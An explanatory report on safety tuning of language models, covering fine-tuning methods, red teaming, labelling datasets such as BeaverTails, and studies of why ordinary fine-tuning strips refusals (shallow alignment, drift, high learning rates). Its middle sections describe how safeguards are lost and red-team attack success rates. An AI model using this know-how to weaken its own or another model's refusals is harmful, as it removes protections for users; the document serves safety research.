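# Outside supervision, data filtering and adversarial data in the safety tuning of language models: why they are needed and what they cost

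## Safety tuning and the outside inputs it uses

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies that release such models want them to help with most requests and turn down a few, such as requests for help building a weapon. Safety alignment is training that makes a model decline or safely handle harmful requests while keeping it useful for everything else. Safety tuning is the set of training steps that produce this behaviour or restore it after it has weakened.

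These steps need information that a model's ordinary training data do not contain. A collection of web pages or customer e-mails, for example, is not labeled to show which requests a model should decline. That information has to come from outside, through human labels, a written policy, a second model that acts as judge, or testers who attack the model and record which attacks succeed. Such supervision takes money and time, and it can also make the model somewhat less useful.

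### Training a language model

A language model first learns, in pre-training, to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a large body of text and code. Reflection AI's Beam model was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Pre-training gives a model most of its knowledge, but Ouyang, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

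Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows the gap by continuing training on examples that pair a request with the response the developer wants. Ouyang's team at OpenAI used about 13,000 requests for this step and hired labelers to write the responses.

Preference training then uses comparisons between responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the best of several responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a simpler method, DPO, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without reinforcement learning.

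These methods are not specific to safety, and a model learns to refuse only if someone puts refusals into the examples and comparisons. The models that Ouyang and colleagues trained followed most instructions even where harm could result, which the researchers had chosen to allow. When a user asked for the most biased text possible, the models wrote more toxic text than untuned models of the same size.

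Adjusting every parameter of a large model (the numbers that training changes) takes a great deal of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper route, low-rank adaptation. The original weight matrix W₀ stays frozen, and training changes only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added on top:

W = W₀ + BA

Suppose W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. At a "rank" of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and together they hold about 131,000 numbers. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training changes B. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the method cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes and shrank the file for each customised version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA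 matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but falls behind on very large ones. The pair of small matrices is usually called an adapter.

### The pipeline, step by step

Safety tuning begins with a policy on what the model should decline and how it should treat borderline cases, such as a parent asking how to recognise grooming. The outside input here is human judgement, often from specialists, and it is still needed after the policy is written. For example, Ouyang and colleagues wrote instructions for their labelers and then kept answering questions about edge cases in a shared chat room.

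Next the developer collects safety examples, which pair harmful or sensitive requests with the desired responses. The requests can come from people or from models. The responses for reasoning models usually come from another model or a human labeler, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). For Beam, Reflection AI's requests included plain harmful ones, disguised ones ("jailbreaks") and harmless ones that look dangerous. The company gave a model the safety policy along with each request and had it write several candidate answers with their reasoning. A judge model removed candidates that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Another model rewrote the remaining candidates to remove recitations of the policy from their reasoning, and the company left the policy out of the training text.

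Labelling requires annotators or a judge model. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) had crowdworkers check each answer against 14 categories of harm and mark it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The workers then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Separate rankings matter because complete instructions for a crime may be both the more helpful answer and the more harmful one, and a single ranking would require each worker to decide alone which matters more. Labels are still noisy, and labellers in the OpenAI project agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

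A data filter removes or down-weights items likely to make the model less safe. It needs a definition of what to remove and a tool for detecting it, typically a classifier. Reflection AI filtered Beam's pre-training text for sexual content and sensitive personal data, and deferred tailored detection of individual harms until future models. Developers also filter data after pre-training, as with the rejected candidate answers described above.

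Red teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make a model behave unsafely, and its outside input is a human or automated attacker. Adversarial data augmentation adds the successful attacks, paired with safe responses, to the training data. Dai and colleagues used no red-team prompts in their first round of training, 464 in the second and 636 in the third. In a similar loop, Reflection AI trained a model, generated prompts that produced harmful answers or needless refusals, and added those prompts to the next round. It also bought 1,500 hours of red teaming from two outside firms.

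This material may make up only a small share of training. Safety items were 1.6% of the supervised data for the teacher model behind Beam's safety behaviour. Safety tasks had a fixed 5% weight in the teacher's reinforcement learning, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one. A judge model supplied the reward, which is the outside input at this stage. For disguised attacks, the judge also received a plain statement of the intent, because the wording alone can mislead a judge as easily as it misleads the model being trained.

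Testing needs requests that the model was not trained on, and preferably testers who did not build it. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that, before releasing its Inkling models, Thinking Machines combined internal tests with work by four independent organisations and a study that fine-tuned the models to draw out their worst capabilities.

Once the model is in use, a run-time classifier can check requests and responses, but it also needs a policy. The classifier described in OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* sorts content according to a policy its user supplies, so the user can change the rules without retraining the classifier.

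### First alignment and later fine-tuning

The steps above are those a developer takes to align a model for the first time. The developer controls the data and the training process, and can spread the expense over every later user.

In downstream fine-tuning, someone trains an already aligned model further on data for their own task. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) describes the usual commercial arrangement, in which a provider aligns and hosts a model, a customer uploads a training file, and the service runs a light second round of training, typically with LoRA. Nobody repeats the expensive RLHF step, so the provider is relying on the model to keep refusing harmful requests. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that it often does not, even after training on harmless material such as school mathematics problems.

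A hosting provider keeps its original safety data and a private set of harmful test requests, and can use both to check a customer's model. Someone fine-tuning an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, may have neither. OpenAI's *gpt oss model card* warns that those who deploy its open models may have to add their own safeguards to match the protection around its hosted models.

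### Three measures

Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of declining. If it answers 8 of 100, the rate is 8%, and lower is better. Hossain and colleagues count any response without a refusal keyword as a successful attack. This method is quick, but it also counts confused, useless replies, so they add a judge model that rates harmfulness from 1 to 5.

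An attack's success rate also depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per goal. If an attacker makes 200 attempts at each of 10 harmful goals and succeeds 20 times in all, the success rate per attempt is 1%. If those 20 successes are spread across 8 of the goals, the success rate per goal is 80%. In tests of Beam, individual attempts rarely worked, but a persistent automated attacker succeeded in most scenarios on cyberattacks, influence operations and general harmful content, and in fewer than half of those on biological and chemical weapons.

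Over-refusal is the opposite failure, in which a model declines harmless requests. A model that declines 4 of 50 harmless requests has an over-refusal rate of 8%. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) measures this rate on harmless prompts that sound sensitive, and counts both indirect and plain refusals. A low attack success rate is informative only alongside the over-refusal rate, because a model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. In Reflection AI's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones.

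The safety tax is the loss of general ability that safety tuning causes. If a model solves 70 of 100 test problems before safety tuning and 64 after it, the tax is 6 percentage points. *SAVeR²* (2026) formally defines the tax for reasoning as performance after alignment minus performance before it, when the result is negative. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term more broadly to include abilities such as writing code and following a conversation. Older work often calls much the same thing the "alignment tax".

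### Four kinds of cost

People write policies, label answers and attack models. OpenAI's 2022 project employed about 40 contractors. Outside red teaming for Beam took 1,500 hours, or nearly nine months of full-time work for one person, not counting the company's own staff or the human-written data it bought.

Compute is the processing used in training. Ouyang and colleagues report that their largest supervised run used 4.9 petaflop/s-days and their largest reinforcement-learning run used 60, where one petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a whole day. Together, the two runs used less than 2% of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days needed to pre-train GPT-3. That is a small addition for a company that has just paid for pre-training. An outsider would instead compare safety training with prompting or filtering, which require no training, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026)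 accordingly lists the need for compute, large datasets and access to the training process as drawbacks of safety training.

Lost usefulness covers over-refusal and the safety tax, and it can far outweigh the cost of compute. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 harmful questions paired with short, fixed refusals. The run took ten minutes on eight graphics processors. Harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8% of test questions, but average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. With 1,000 safety examples that contained long reasoning instead, accuracy fell only to 56.3%, but harmful answers fell only to 30.8%. The experiment shows that a short training run can greatly weaken a model's reasoning, but its recipe was deliberately simple, so it is poor evidence about how much usefulness a careful developer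 would lose.

Extra compute can sometimes restore usefulness lost in safety tuning. When Reflection AI enlarged its safety teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, with the same data and recipe, over-refusal fell by nearly half, but performance on harmful requests got slightly worse.

The fourth drawback is delay, because red teamers have to wait for a trained model before each round, and each retrained model has to be tested again. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, OpenAI postponed the release of its open-weight model in July 2025 for additional safety testing.

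### A running example

To build a customer service assistant, a small team at an online shop might download an open, already aligned model with 8 billion parameters and fine-tune it on 10,000 past dialogues about deliveries, refunds and lost passwords. That dataset is mid-sized by the standards of research on this problem, since the training sets in Hossain and colleagues' toolkit range from 1,000 to about 50,000 items.

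The team uses LoRA. Thinking Machines counts 0.70 billion adapter parameters for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at rank 256. The number is proportional to the rank, so a rank-16 adapter would have about 44 million parameters, or about half a percent of the model. A small company can easily afford the fine-tuning, but the outside inputs are harder to obtain.

| Step | Outside input | What the team starts with |
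|---|---|---|
| Policy | Decisions about what to decline | The original developer's usage rules |
| Requests and responses | Writers or another model | 10,000 dialogues, no safety examples |
| Labelling | Annotators or a judge model | No annotators |
| Filtering | A definition of harm and a classifier | A rough check by staff |
| Red teaming | Human or automated attackers | A few hours of staff time |
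| Training | Safety examples or a reward signal | Task data only |
| Testing | Unseen harmful and harmless requests | Public test sets |
| Monitoring | A run-time classifier and its policy | An open classifier, if the budget allows |

The team will judge its new model on dialogues held back from training. Those contain almost no requests that a model should refuse, so the assistant's customer service score could go up even as it loses much of its safety alignment.

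## Why fine-tuned models lose safety without outside correction

Downstream fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters, written θ, to make the responses in the task data more probable. For a request x and a desired response y, the loss is −log p(y|x), which is close to zero when the model gives y a probability near 1 and grows as that probability falls. Training minimises the average over all N examples:

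L_task(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Every term in the sum belongs to a request in the task data. The online shop's 10,000 dialogues contribute terms about deliveries, refunds and passwords, and none of those terms changes if the model becomes willing to help plan a burglary. Developers who want the loss to reflect such a change can add a second term:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ L_safety(θ)

The safety loss L_safety is an average over safety examples, and λ is its weight in the training objective. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) scores each safety example by how much fine-tuning has lowered the probability of the desired response. If the original model assigned a refusal a probability of 0.9 and the fine-tuned model assigns it 0.3, the score is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. Calculating this score requires a harmful request and a response that someone has judged right for it.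 The task data contain neither, so both have to come from outside.

Ordinary fine-tuning sets λ, the weight on safety loss, to 0. Suppose training could produce either of two models. Model A has a task loss of 1.20 and a safety loss of 0.1, while model B has a task loss of 1.19 and a safety loss of 2.0 because it has largely stopped refusing harmful requests. At λ = 0, B has the lower total loss by 0.01. At λ = 0.1, A has the lower total loss, at 1.21 compared with 1.39 for B.

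Still, training need not reach model B just because the loss permits it. Fine-tuning starts from an aligned model and moves only where the task data push it. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee et al., 2026) considers what would happen if that push were in a random direction. If refusals depend on d directions in a space of n parameters, only about d/n of a random step's squared length falls in those directions. With 100 sensitive directions in an 8-billion-parameter model, that is one part in 80 million, and refusals should survive almost any unrelated training. In practice they often don't, so a full explanation must cover both the objective and why harmless data push a model along the directions that refusals depend on.

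### What harmless data do to refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass through Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, and then tested them on 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5. The share of responses rated 5, the most harmful, rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama, even though they had used the officially recommended settings for Llama. Higher learning rates (larger steps at each update) and smaller batches generally made the models less safe.

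Later results vary widely. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak et al., 2025) attributes much of the damage to poor training settings. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, another general instruction dataset, gave an attack success rate of 16%. With better settings, the rate was about 5%, at similar usefulness and without any safety data. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu et al., 2026) reports no loss of safety after training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples. The model's average harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.01 before training and 1.00 after.

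Well-meaning users can also make a model less safe by fine-tuning it. *DataRx* (2026) reports that raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.0002 made all three models tested lose much more safety on most tasks. The higher rate also tended to give better task accuracy, so a team that picks its settings by task accuracy alone is likely to pick the more damaging ones. One of the models, Mistral, lost a good deal of safety even at the lower rate.

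Comparing these numbers across studies is risky. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out that most researchers run each experiment once, with one group of settings, and that different judge models can rate the same text differently. Researchers have also reported opposite effects of training for more passes through the data. Comparisons within a single study are more reliable, so the rest of this section is based on those.

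### Refusals that depend on the first few words

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists more than half a dozen proposed mechanisms by which fine-tuning weakens safety. One of the best supported is that alignment mostly changes how a response begins, which *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls shallow safety alignment.

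Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety alignment, gave harmful responses 68.6% of the time. Forcing it to start every response with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut that share to 2.1% without any training. Text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one, and models learn that pattern in pre-training. Alignment can therefore produce a very low attack success rate by changing little more than the opening of responses.

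The arithmetic is simple. The probability of a harmful response h is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that token:

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

If alignment lowers the probability of a harmful opening to 0.001, the whole harmful response has a probability of at most 0.001, even if the model is certain to continue after that opening. The usual training methods do little to make the model less likely to continue. People who write example refusals start refusing at the first word, so supervised fine-tuning never shows a model how to stop halfway through a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning scores responses that the model generates, and once nearly all of them open with a refusal, harmful continuations almost never occur and so are almost never penalized.

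To find out whether fine-tuning does its damage at the start of the response, Qi and colleagues changed the training loss so that the first five tokens could not move far from the aligned model. At each position t, their method multiplies the usual update by a weight:

w_t = 2σ(β_t Δ_t), where Δ_t = log p_aligned(y_t) − log p_θ(y_t)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and σ(0) is one half, so every weight is 1 when training begins. If training has made a token 2.7 times as probable as in the aligned model, Δ_t is −1. At the second to fifth tokens, where β_t is 2, the weight drops to 0.24 and further change slows sharply. After the fifth token, where β_t is 0.1, the weight is still 0.95.

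Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries, raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the constraint, the rate was 3.2%, and the summary score fell only from 51.7 to 50.1. The trade-off was worse on school mathematics, where ordinary fine-tuning raised the attack success rate only to 3.3% and the constraint reduced accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%. A Gemma model lost almost no safety when fine-tuned on any of the harmless tasks, so its results don't help to test the idea.

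The more recent *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It describes a method that keeps a model's confidence steady on a small set of safety-related tokens, wherever they occur, and reports that the model still refuses harmful requests. These experiments show where the damage occurs, but not why harmless data would cause it. Wang and colleagues suggest one reason. If a model would have refused a harmless request before fine-tuning, training it to answer replaces a refusal with compliance, and this change can carry over to harmful requests.

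### Similarity between safety data and task data

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) hypothesized that a model's safety is more fragile when its original alignment data resemble the later task data. Developers seldom publish their alignment data, so the team aligned its own models. It trained base Llama-2 models on 52,000 ordinary conversations plus safety examples from a pool of 7,774 harmful prompts with Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses.

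To measure similarity, the researchers fed each example to a model and recorded its internal state at the last token as a list of numbers. They compared these lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For each task, they aligned one model on the safety examples most similar to the task data, one on the least similar and one on a random selection. They then fine-tuned all three on the task.

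The models usually ended up less safe when their safety data resembled the fine-tuning task. On harmless tasks, the gap reached about 10 percentage points. For example, after fine-tuning on SAMSum, a 13-billion-parameter model aligned on 5,000 safety examples gave harmful responses to 80.33% of test requests if those examples were similar to the task and 70.00% if they were dissimilar.

That gap of about 10 points is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that fails on 70% of harmful requests is unsafe, so most of the damage has some other cause. Some of the gap also existed before fine-tuning, when the similar-data models averaged 16.67% over the study's four tasks and the dissimilar-data models averaged 10.33%. The amount of safety data mattered more in this case, since a model aligned on the whole pool of 7,774 examples finished at 53.33%. The results also didn't always follow the predicted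 order. When a 7-billion-parameter model had only 1,000 safety examples and then trained on Alpaca, random selection did worst, at 56.33%, compared with 48.33% for similar data and 45.33% for dissimilar data.

Hsiung and colleagues suggest that similar examples activate the same internal pathways, so task training overwrites the weights that hold the safety behaviour. To test this, they tracked the models during fine-tuning on openly harmful data. After five steps the similar-data model was at 73.33% and the dissimilar-data model at 70.33%, and after 20 steps they were at 82% and 79%. The similar-data model was higher both times, which fits the hypothesis, but a three-point difference in behaviour is very weak evidence about which weights changed.

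In contrast, Kim and colleagues found that ORCA, the most similar of three instruction sets to a public safety dataset, was also the least harmful. No attacks succeeded after fine-tuning on 15,000 ORCA examples, whereas 18.46% succeeded after fine-tuning on Alpaca. But all the similarity scores were tiny, and the safety dataset was not the one Meta had used, so this result does not clearly refute the similarity explanation. In the theoretical analysis in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the trade-off between safety and task performance depends on data similarity and other factors, including the shape of the alignment loss. On present evidence, similarity modestly affects how much safety a model loses but is not the main cause.

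### Conflicting examples or general drift

Another explanation is that a few training examples cause the loss of safety. Each example has a gradient, the direction in which it pushes the parameters. Some harmless examples may happen to push them in a direction that makes the model refuse harmful requests less often, in which case removing those examples should keep the model safe.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Safety Routing Breaks* using two models, each in three versions: as released, with extra training on 256 safety examples, and with extra training on about 10,000. They fine-tuned every version on harmless Alpaca examples, either adjusting all parameters or using LoRA. The table gives the attack success rates.

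| Model and extra safety examples | Before | 100 examples, all parameters | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all parameters | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, none | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama, about 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, none | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |
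| Qwen, 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 69.4% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, about 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 57.6% | 16.7% |

With full-parameter training, 100 harmless examples were enough to destroy most of the safety alignment in every version. LoRA protected it well with 100 examples but much less with 5,000, which is closer to the shop's situation. A perfect score before fine-tuning did not reliably predict safety afterward. The Llama version with 256 extra safety examples started at a perfect 0% but finished worse than the released model in all four conditions.

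The researchers then ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched the gradient from openly harmful data, and trained on the 100 that matched least. For the Llama version with 256 extra safety examples, the attack success rate was 54.2%, compared with 83.0% after training on 100 random examples. A second ranking method gave 61.8%. For the version with 10,000 safety examples, the low-conflict examples chosen by the second method led to a higher attack success rate than random ones (70.6% compared with 63.4%). Conflicting examples can therefore make a safety collapse more severe, but it can also happen without them.

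These training runs were harsh enough that the released Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after only 100 examples. Its loss of refusals was therefore part of wider damage. Qwen is better evidence of a loss specific to safety, because its MMLU score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7% while its attack success rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

Measuring conflict at the start of training may also miss conflict that develops later. Springer and colleagues show how this could happen with an expansion of the path that the parameters follow over training time t:

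θ(t) − θ(0) = −t g + (t²/2) H g + …

Here g is the gradient at the start and H describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. Even if the first term has no component in the directions that refusals depend on, the second term can have one, because the path bends. Movement in those directions then grows with t², and the harm grows with the square of that movement, or t⁴. Doubling the length of a short training run would therefore multiply the harm by 16.

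The derivation assumes small updates and a starting model that is perfectly aligned. It applies only where the path bends towards the sensitive directions, so results like those of Wang's team, who found no measurable loss of safety, do not contradict it. The experiments support the theory only in part. In full-parameter training of two small models, a measure of the total update's overlap with the sensitive directions separated most harmless datasets from damaging ones, but the measure did not work well for LoRA. The bending term took too much compute to calculate, so the t⁴ rule remains untested.

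Guo and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests, but that fine-tuning breaks the link between recognising them and refusing. When they decoded the fine-tuned model's internal state layer by layer, the signal for refusal words still rose through the later layers, but the signal for compliant words rose higher. They also copied the last layer's state from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This second result is weak evidence, because the last layer's state determines the next token almost directly, so copying it more or less guarantees the outcome.

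Recovery experiments are more convincing evidence that safety behaviours survive fine-tuning. After training on 100 harmless examples, 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Ten examples probably could not teach a model from scratch what is harmful across 11 categories. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* likewise concludes that fine-tuning, including with LoRA, shifts safety behaviours to less influential parts of the model without erasing them.

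*RefusalGuard*, by contrast, reports that the internal directions associated with refusal themselves move during fine-tuning. However, that experiment trained on harmful requests and answers, which may well do deeper damage than training on Alpaca.

Together, the experiments suggest that general drift is the main cause. Models tend to lose more safety when the updates are larger and less restricted, which fits the effects of learning rate, batch size and LoRA. Shallow alignment helps explain why a small drift can do so much harm, because changing the first few tokens is enough to turn a refusal into an answer.

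### Defining harm, keeping the definition and covering new requests

People often say that fine-tuning needs safety data. That statement runs together three needs, and they are not equally hard to avoid.

Whatever the training method, someone has to decide what counts as harmful. The shop's dialogues fit both a policy that lets the assistant explain how to unlock a phone and one that forbids it, so analyzing them cannot show which policy to use. The team does not have to write a policy from scratch, because a fine-tuned model that stays close to the original keeps the original developer's policy, and some researchers argue that models can already identify unsafe requests. But relying on either source is still a decision about what to allow, and it may be the wrong one for a shop, since a general policy may not cover a customer who wants help with a false refund claim.

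The second need, for training to carry that definition into the new model, depends much more on the method. Kim's team kept attack success to about 5% with no safety examples, and the constraint on the first five tokens used only the aligned model's own probabilities. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* reports that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, maintains safety guardrails. That method also limits how far the model can move from its starting point. In all these cases the safety information comes from earlier alignment work. If λ is 0 and nothing else limits how far the model moves, whether refusals survive depends on the model, the data and the learning rate.

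Adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data does not guarantee that a model stays as safe as it was. When Qi and colleagues mixed between 250 and 1,000 of them into the Alpaca data used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of harmful responses fell from 31.8% to roughly 20%, still far above the 5.5% before fine-tuning. They found this unsurprising because the model was first aligned with RLHF, while their repair used only supervised examples.

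Coverage is the hardest need to meet, because a model will receive requests that nobody tried during training. Even on the requests that a developer has collected, a good average can hide failures. Suppose fine-tuning changes nothing on 190 of 200 safety examples but lowers the probability of the right refusal from 0.9 to 0.3 on the other 10. The log probability then falls by 1.1 on each of those 10, but by only 0.055 on average. That would pass a limit of 0.1, even though the model has lost most of its tendency to refuse on one request in 20. Entesari and Fazlyab prove that this can happen with any limit on the average, and they propose limiting the share of examples that get noticeably worse. Losses are uneven in practice too. In the 2023 experiments, harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more than refusals in other categories.

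A limit on the share of failures still applies only to examples that someone has collected. No collection contains every harmful request, so confidence about the rest has to come from how well the training generalises. The recovery from 10 examples suggests that it can generalise well, but that test used direct requests in familiar categories and did not include new kinds of disguise. Better training could reduce the number of fresh examples that each new attack requires, but someone would still need to try requests that the model has never seen, because the training loss contains no information about them.

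## Obtaining safety labels and demonstrations, and their price

A safety label marks a response to a particular request as safe or unsafe. A demonstration is a full response for the model to imitate. Developers can pay people to write demonstrations, as OpenAI did in 2022, or they can generate several responses to each request, label them and keep the best safe one. Labelling is usually quicker because people read responses instead of writing them, but it only works if people can agree on which responses are safe.

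### From a written policy to a label

Two public datasets from Peking University document the process in unusual detail, including what went wrong. The earlier one, *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), started with a policy that divided harm into 14 categories, such as self-harm, privacy violation and financial crime. The policy was supplemented with rules for awkward cases. For example, a false statement counts as harmful only if it bears on safety, law or morality, so a wrong answer about how much salt is safe to eat is harmful, but one about an election is not.

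The requests came from a pool of more than 28,000 red-team prompts, including questions from a collection that Anthropic had published. Alpaca-7B, an early model with weak safety alignment, generated several responses to each request. A well-aligned model would have refused nearly everything, leaving little to compare.

Workers then checked each answer against the 14 categories and ranked the answers twice, as in Safe RLHF. They judged each question and answer together, so a harmful question could be part of a safe pair if the answer steered the user away from harm. In the harmlessness ranking, workers had to place every safe answer above every unsafe one, and answers with advice or legal facts above bare refusals. In the helpfulness ranking, they ignored law and morality and asked only whether the answer did what the user wanted.

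In the final step, the labelling contractor's own reviewers checked each batch, and the researchers then sampled at least 10% of it and accepted it if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels. They rejected every batch in the first two weeks. Although the contractor had picked the 70 workers from about 200 candidates with a test that required 90% accuracy, the workers were at first labelling and ranking in a single pass, and they disagreed with the researchers about what a harmless answer to a harmful question looks like. Much of the ranking data was unusable. Agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months, helped greatly by splitting the task into a series of yes-or-no questions about categories, followed by the rankings.

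*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), the later dataset, combined human and AI labelling. Models wrote 77.6% of the requests, working from human examples. GPT-4 suggested and explained a label for each question and answer, and a worker made the final decision. GPT-4 then inspected 20% of each batch and sent the batch back if fewer than 80% of those labels passed. Human inspectors and then researchers sampled what remained, and both required a pass rate of 85%. The team added the AI inspector because human inspection had been the main bottleneck in the BeaverTails project. Each inspector needed frequent contact with the researchers, so hiring more of them was hard.

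| | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 16,851 | 44,600 |
| Safety labels | 333,963, on 99,734 distinct pairs | 265,000 pairs |
| Preference comparisons | 361,903 | 166,800 |
| Harm categories | 14 | 19, with three levels of severity |
| Workers | 70 | 28 |
| Estimated hourly wage | $7.02–9.09 | $8.02–9.07 |
| AI help with labelling | None | Suggested labels, first inspection |

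### Why training needs two sets of labels

Safe RLHF, the training method that Dai and colleagues developed at the same university, uses both kinds of judgement. Its objective is to maximise helpfulness while keeping expected harm under a limit:

maximise E[R(y, x)] subject to E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0

Here x is a request and y is the model's response. R is a reward model's score for helpfulness, and C is a cost model's score for harm, which should be positive for unsafe responses and negative for safe ones. The number d sets how strict the limit is. If d is 0, the average of C must be 0 or less, and if d is 1, it must be −1 or less.

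The helpfulness rankings are enough to train R, because only the order of its scores matters. Harmlessness rankings are not enough to train C. Suppose workers rank response A as more harmful than response B. Costs of 3 and 1 fit that ranking, but so do costs of −1 and −3, which would make both responses safe. The separate safe-or-unsafe labels fix where zero lies. The cost model's loss for a pair of responses therefore has one term for the ranking and one for each label:

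L_C = −log σ(C(y_w) − C(y_l)) − log σ(s_w C(y_w)) − log σ(s_l C(y_l))

Here, y_w is the more harmful response, y_l is the less harmful one, and s is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The last two terms make σ(C) an estimate of the probability that a response is unsafe, so a cost C of 2 corresponds to 88% and a cost of −2 to 12%.

During training, the method subtracts the cost from the reward with a weight λ. The weight rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once the model is safe enough, so training does not keep making the model more cautious and less useful. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights, and none did as well on both usefulness and safety. After three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of harmful responses to their test requests had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%.

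The limit applies only to the average, so a few responses can still be very harmful. Dai's team would have preferred a limit on every response, but reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee one.

Asking for separate judgements also makes the workers more consistent. They agreed with one another on 69.00% of helpfulness rankings and 66.53% of safety judgements, compared with 61.65% of single overall preferences. Researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels they inspected, but fewer than 80% of the overall preferences.

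How much this helps the trained model is less certain. In the PKU-SafeRLHF experiments, three Alpaca models trained on separate labels were more harmless than their original versions in 86.5%, 94.0% and 92.5% of comparisons, compared with 86.1%, 88.6% and 86.8% when trained on single preferences. The gain was between 0.4 and 5.7 percentage points, and some of it may come from the training algorithm, which Ji and colleagues changed along with the labels.

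### Disagreement and what a majority vote hides

In the full BeaverTails dataset, workers agreed on 81.68% of safe-or-unsafe labels and 60.91% of harmlessness rankings, but some of this agreement is due to chance. About 55% of the labels were "unsafe", so two workers guessing in that proportion would agree about 51% of the time. The actual rate is about 63% of the way from that chance level to perfect agreement. For the rankings, guessing would produce 50% agreement, and the actual rate is only about 22% of the way from there to 100%, so one worker's harmlessness ranking is a very noisy signal for training a model.

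Disagreement among raters is easier to see when more people rate each item. In DICES, a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations, 123 people rated each conversation for safety. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports agreement of 0.24 on a dataset with 123 ratings per item, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

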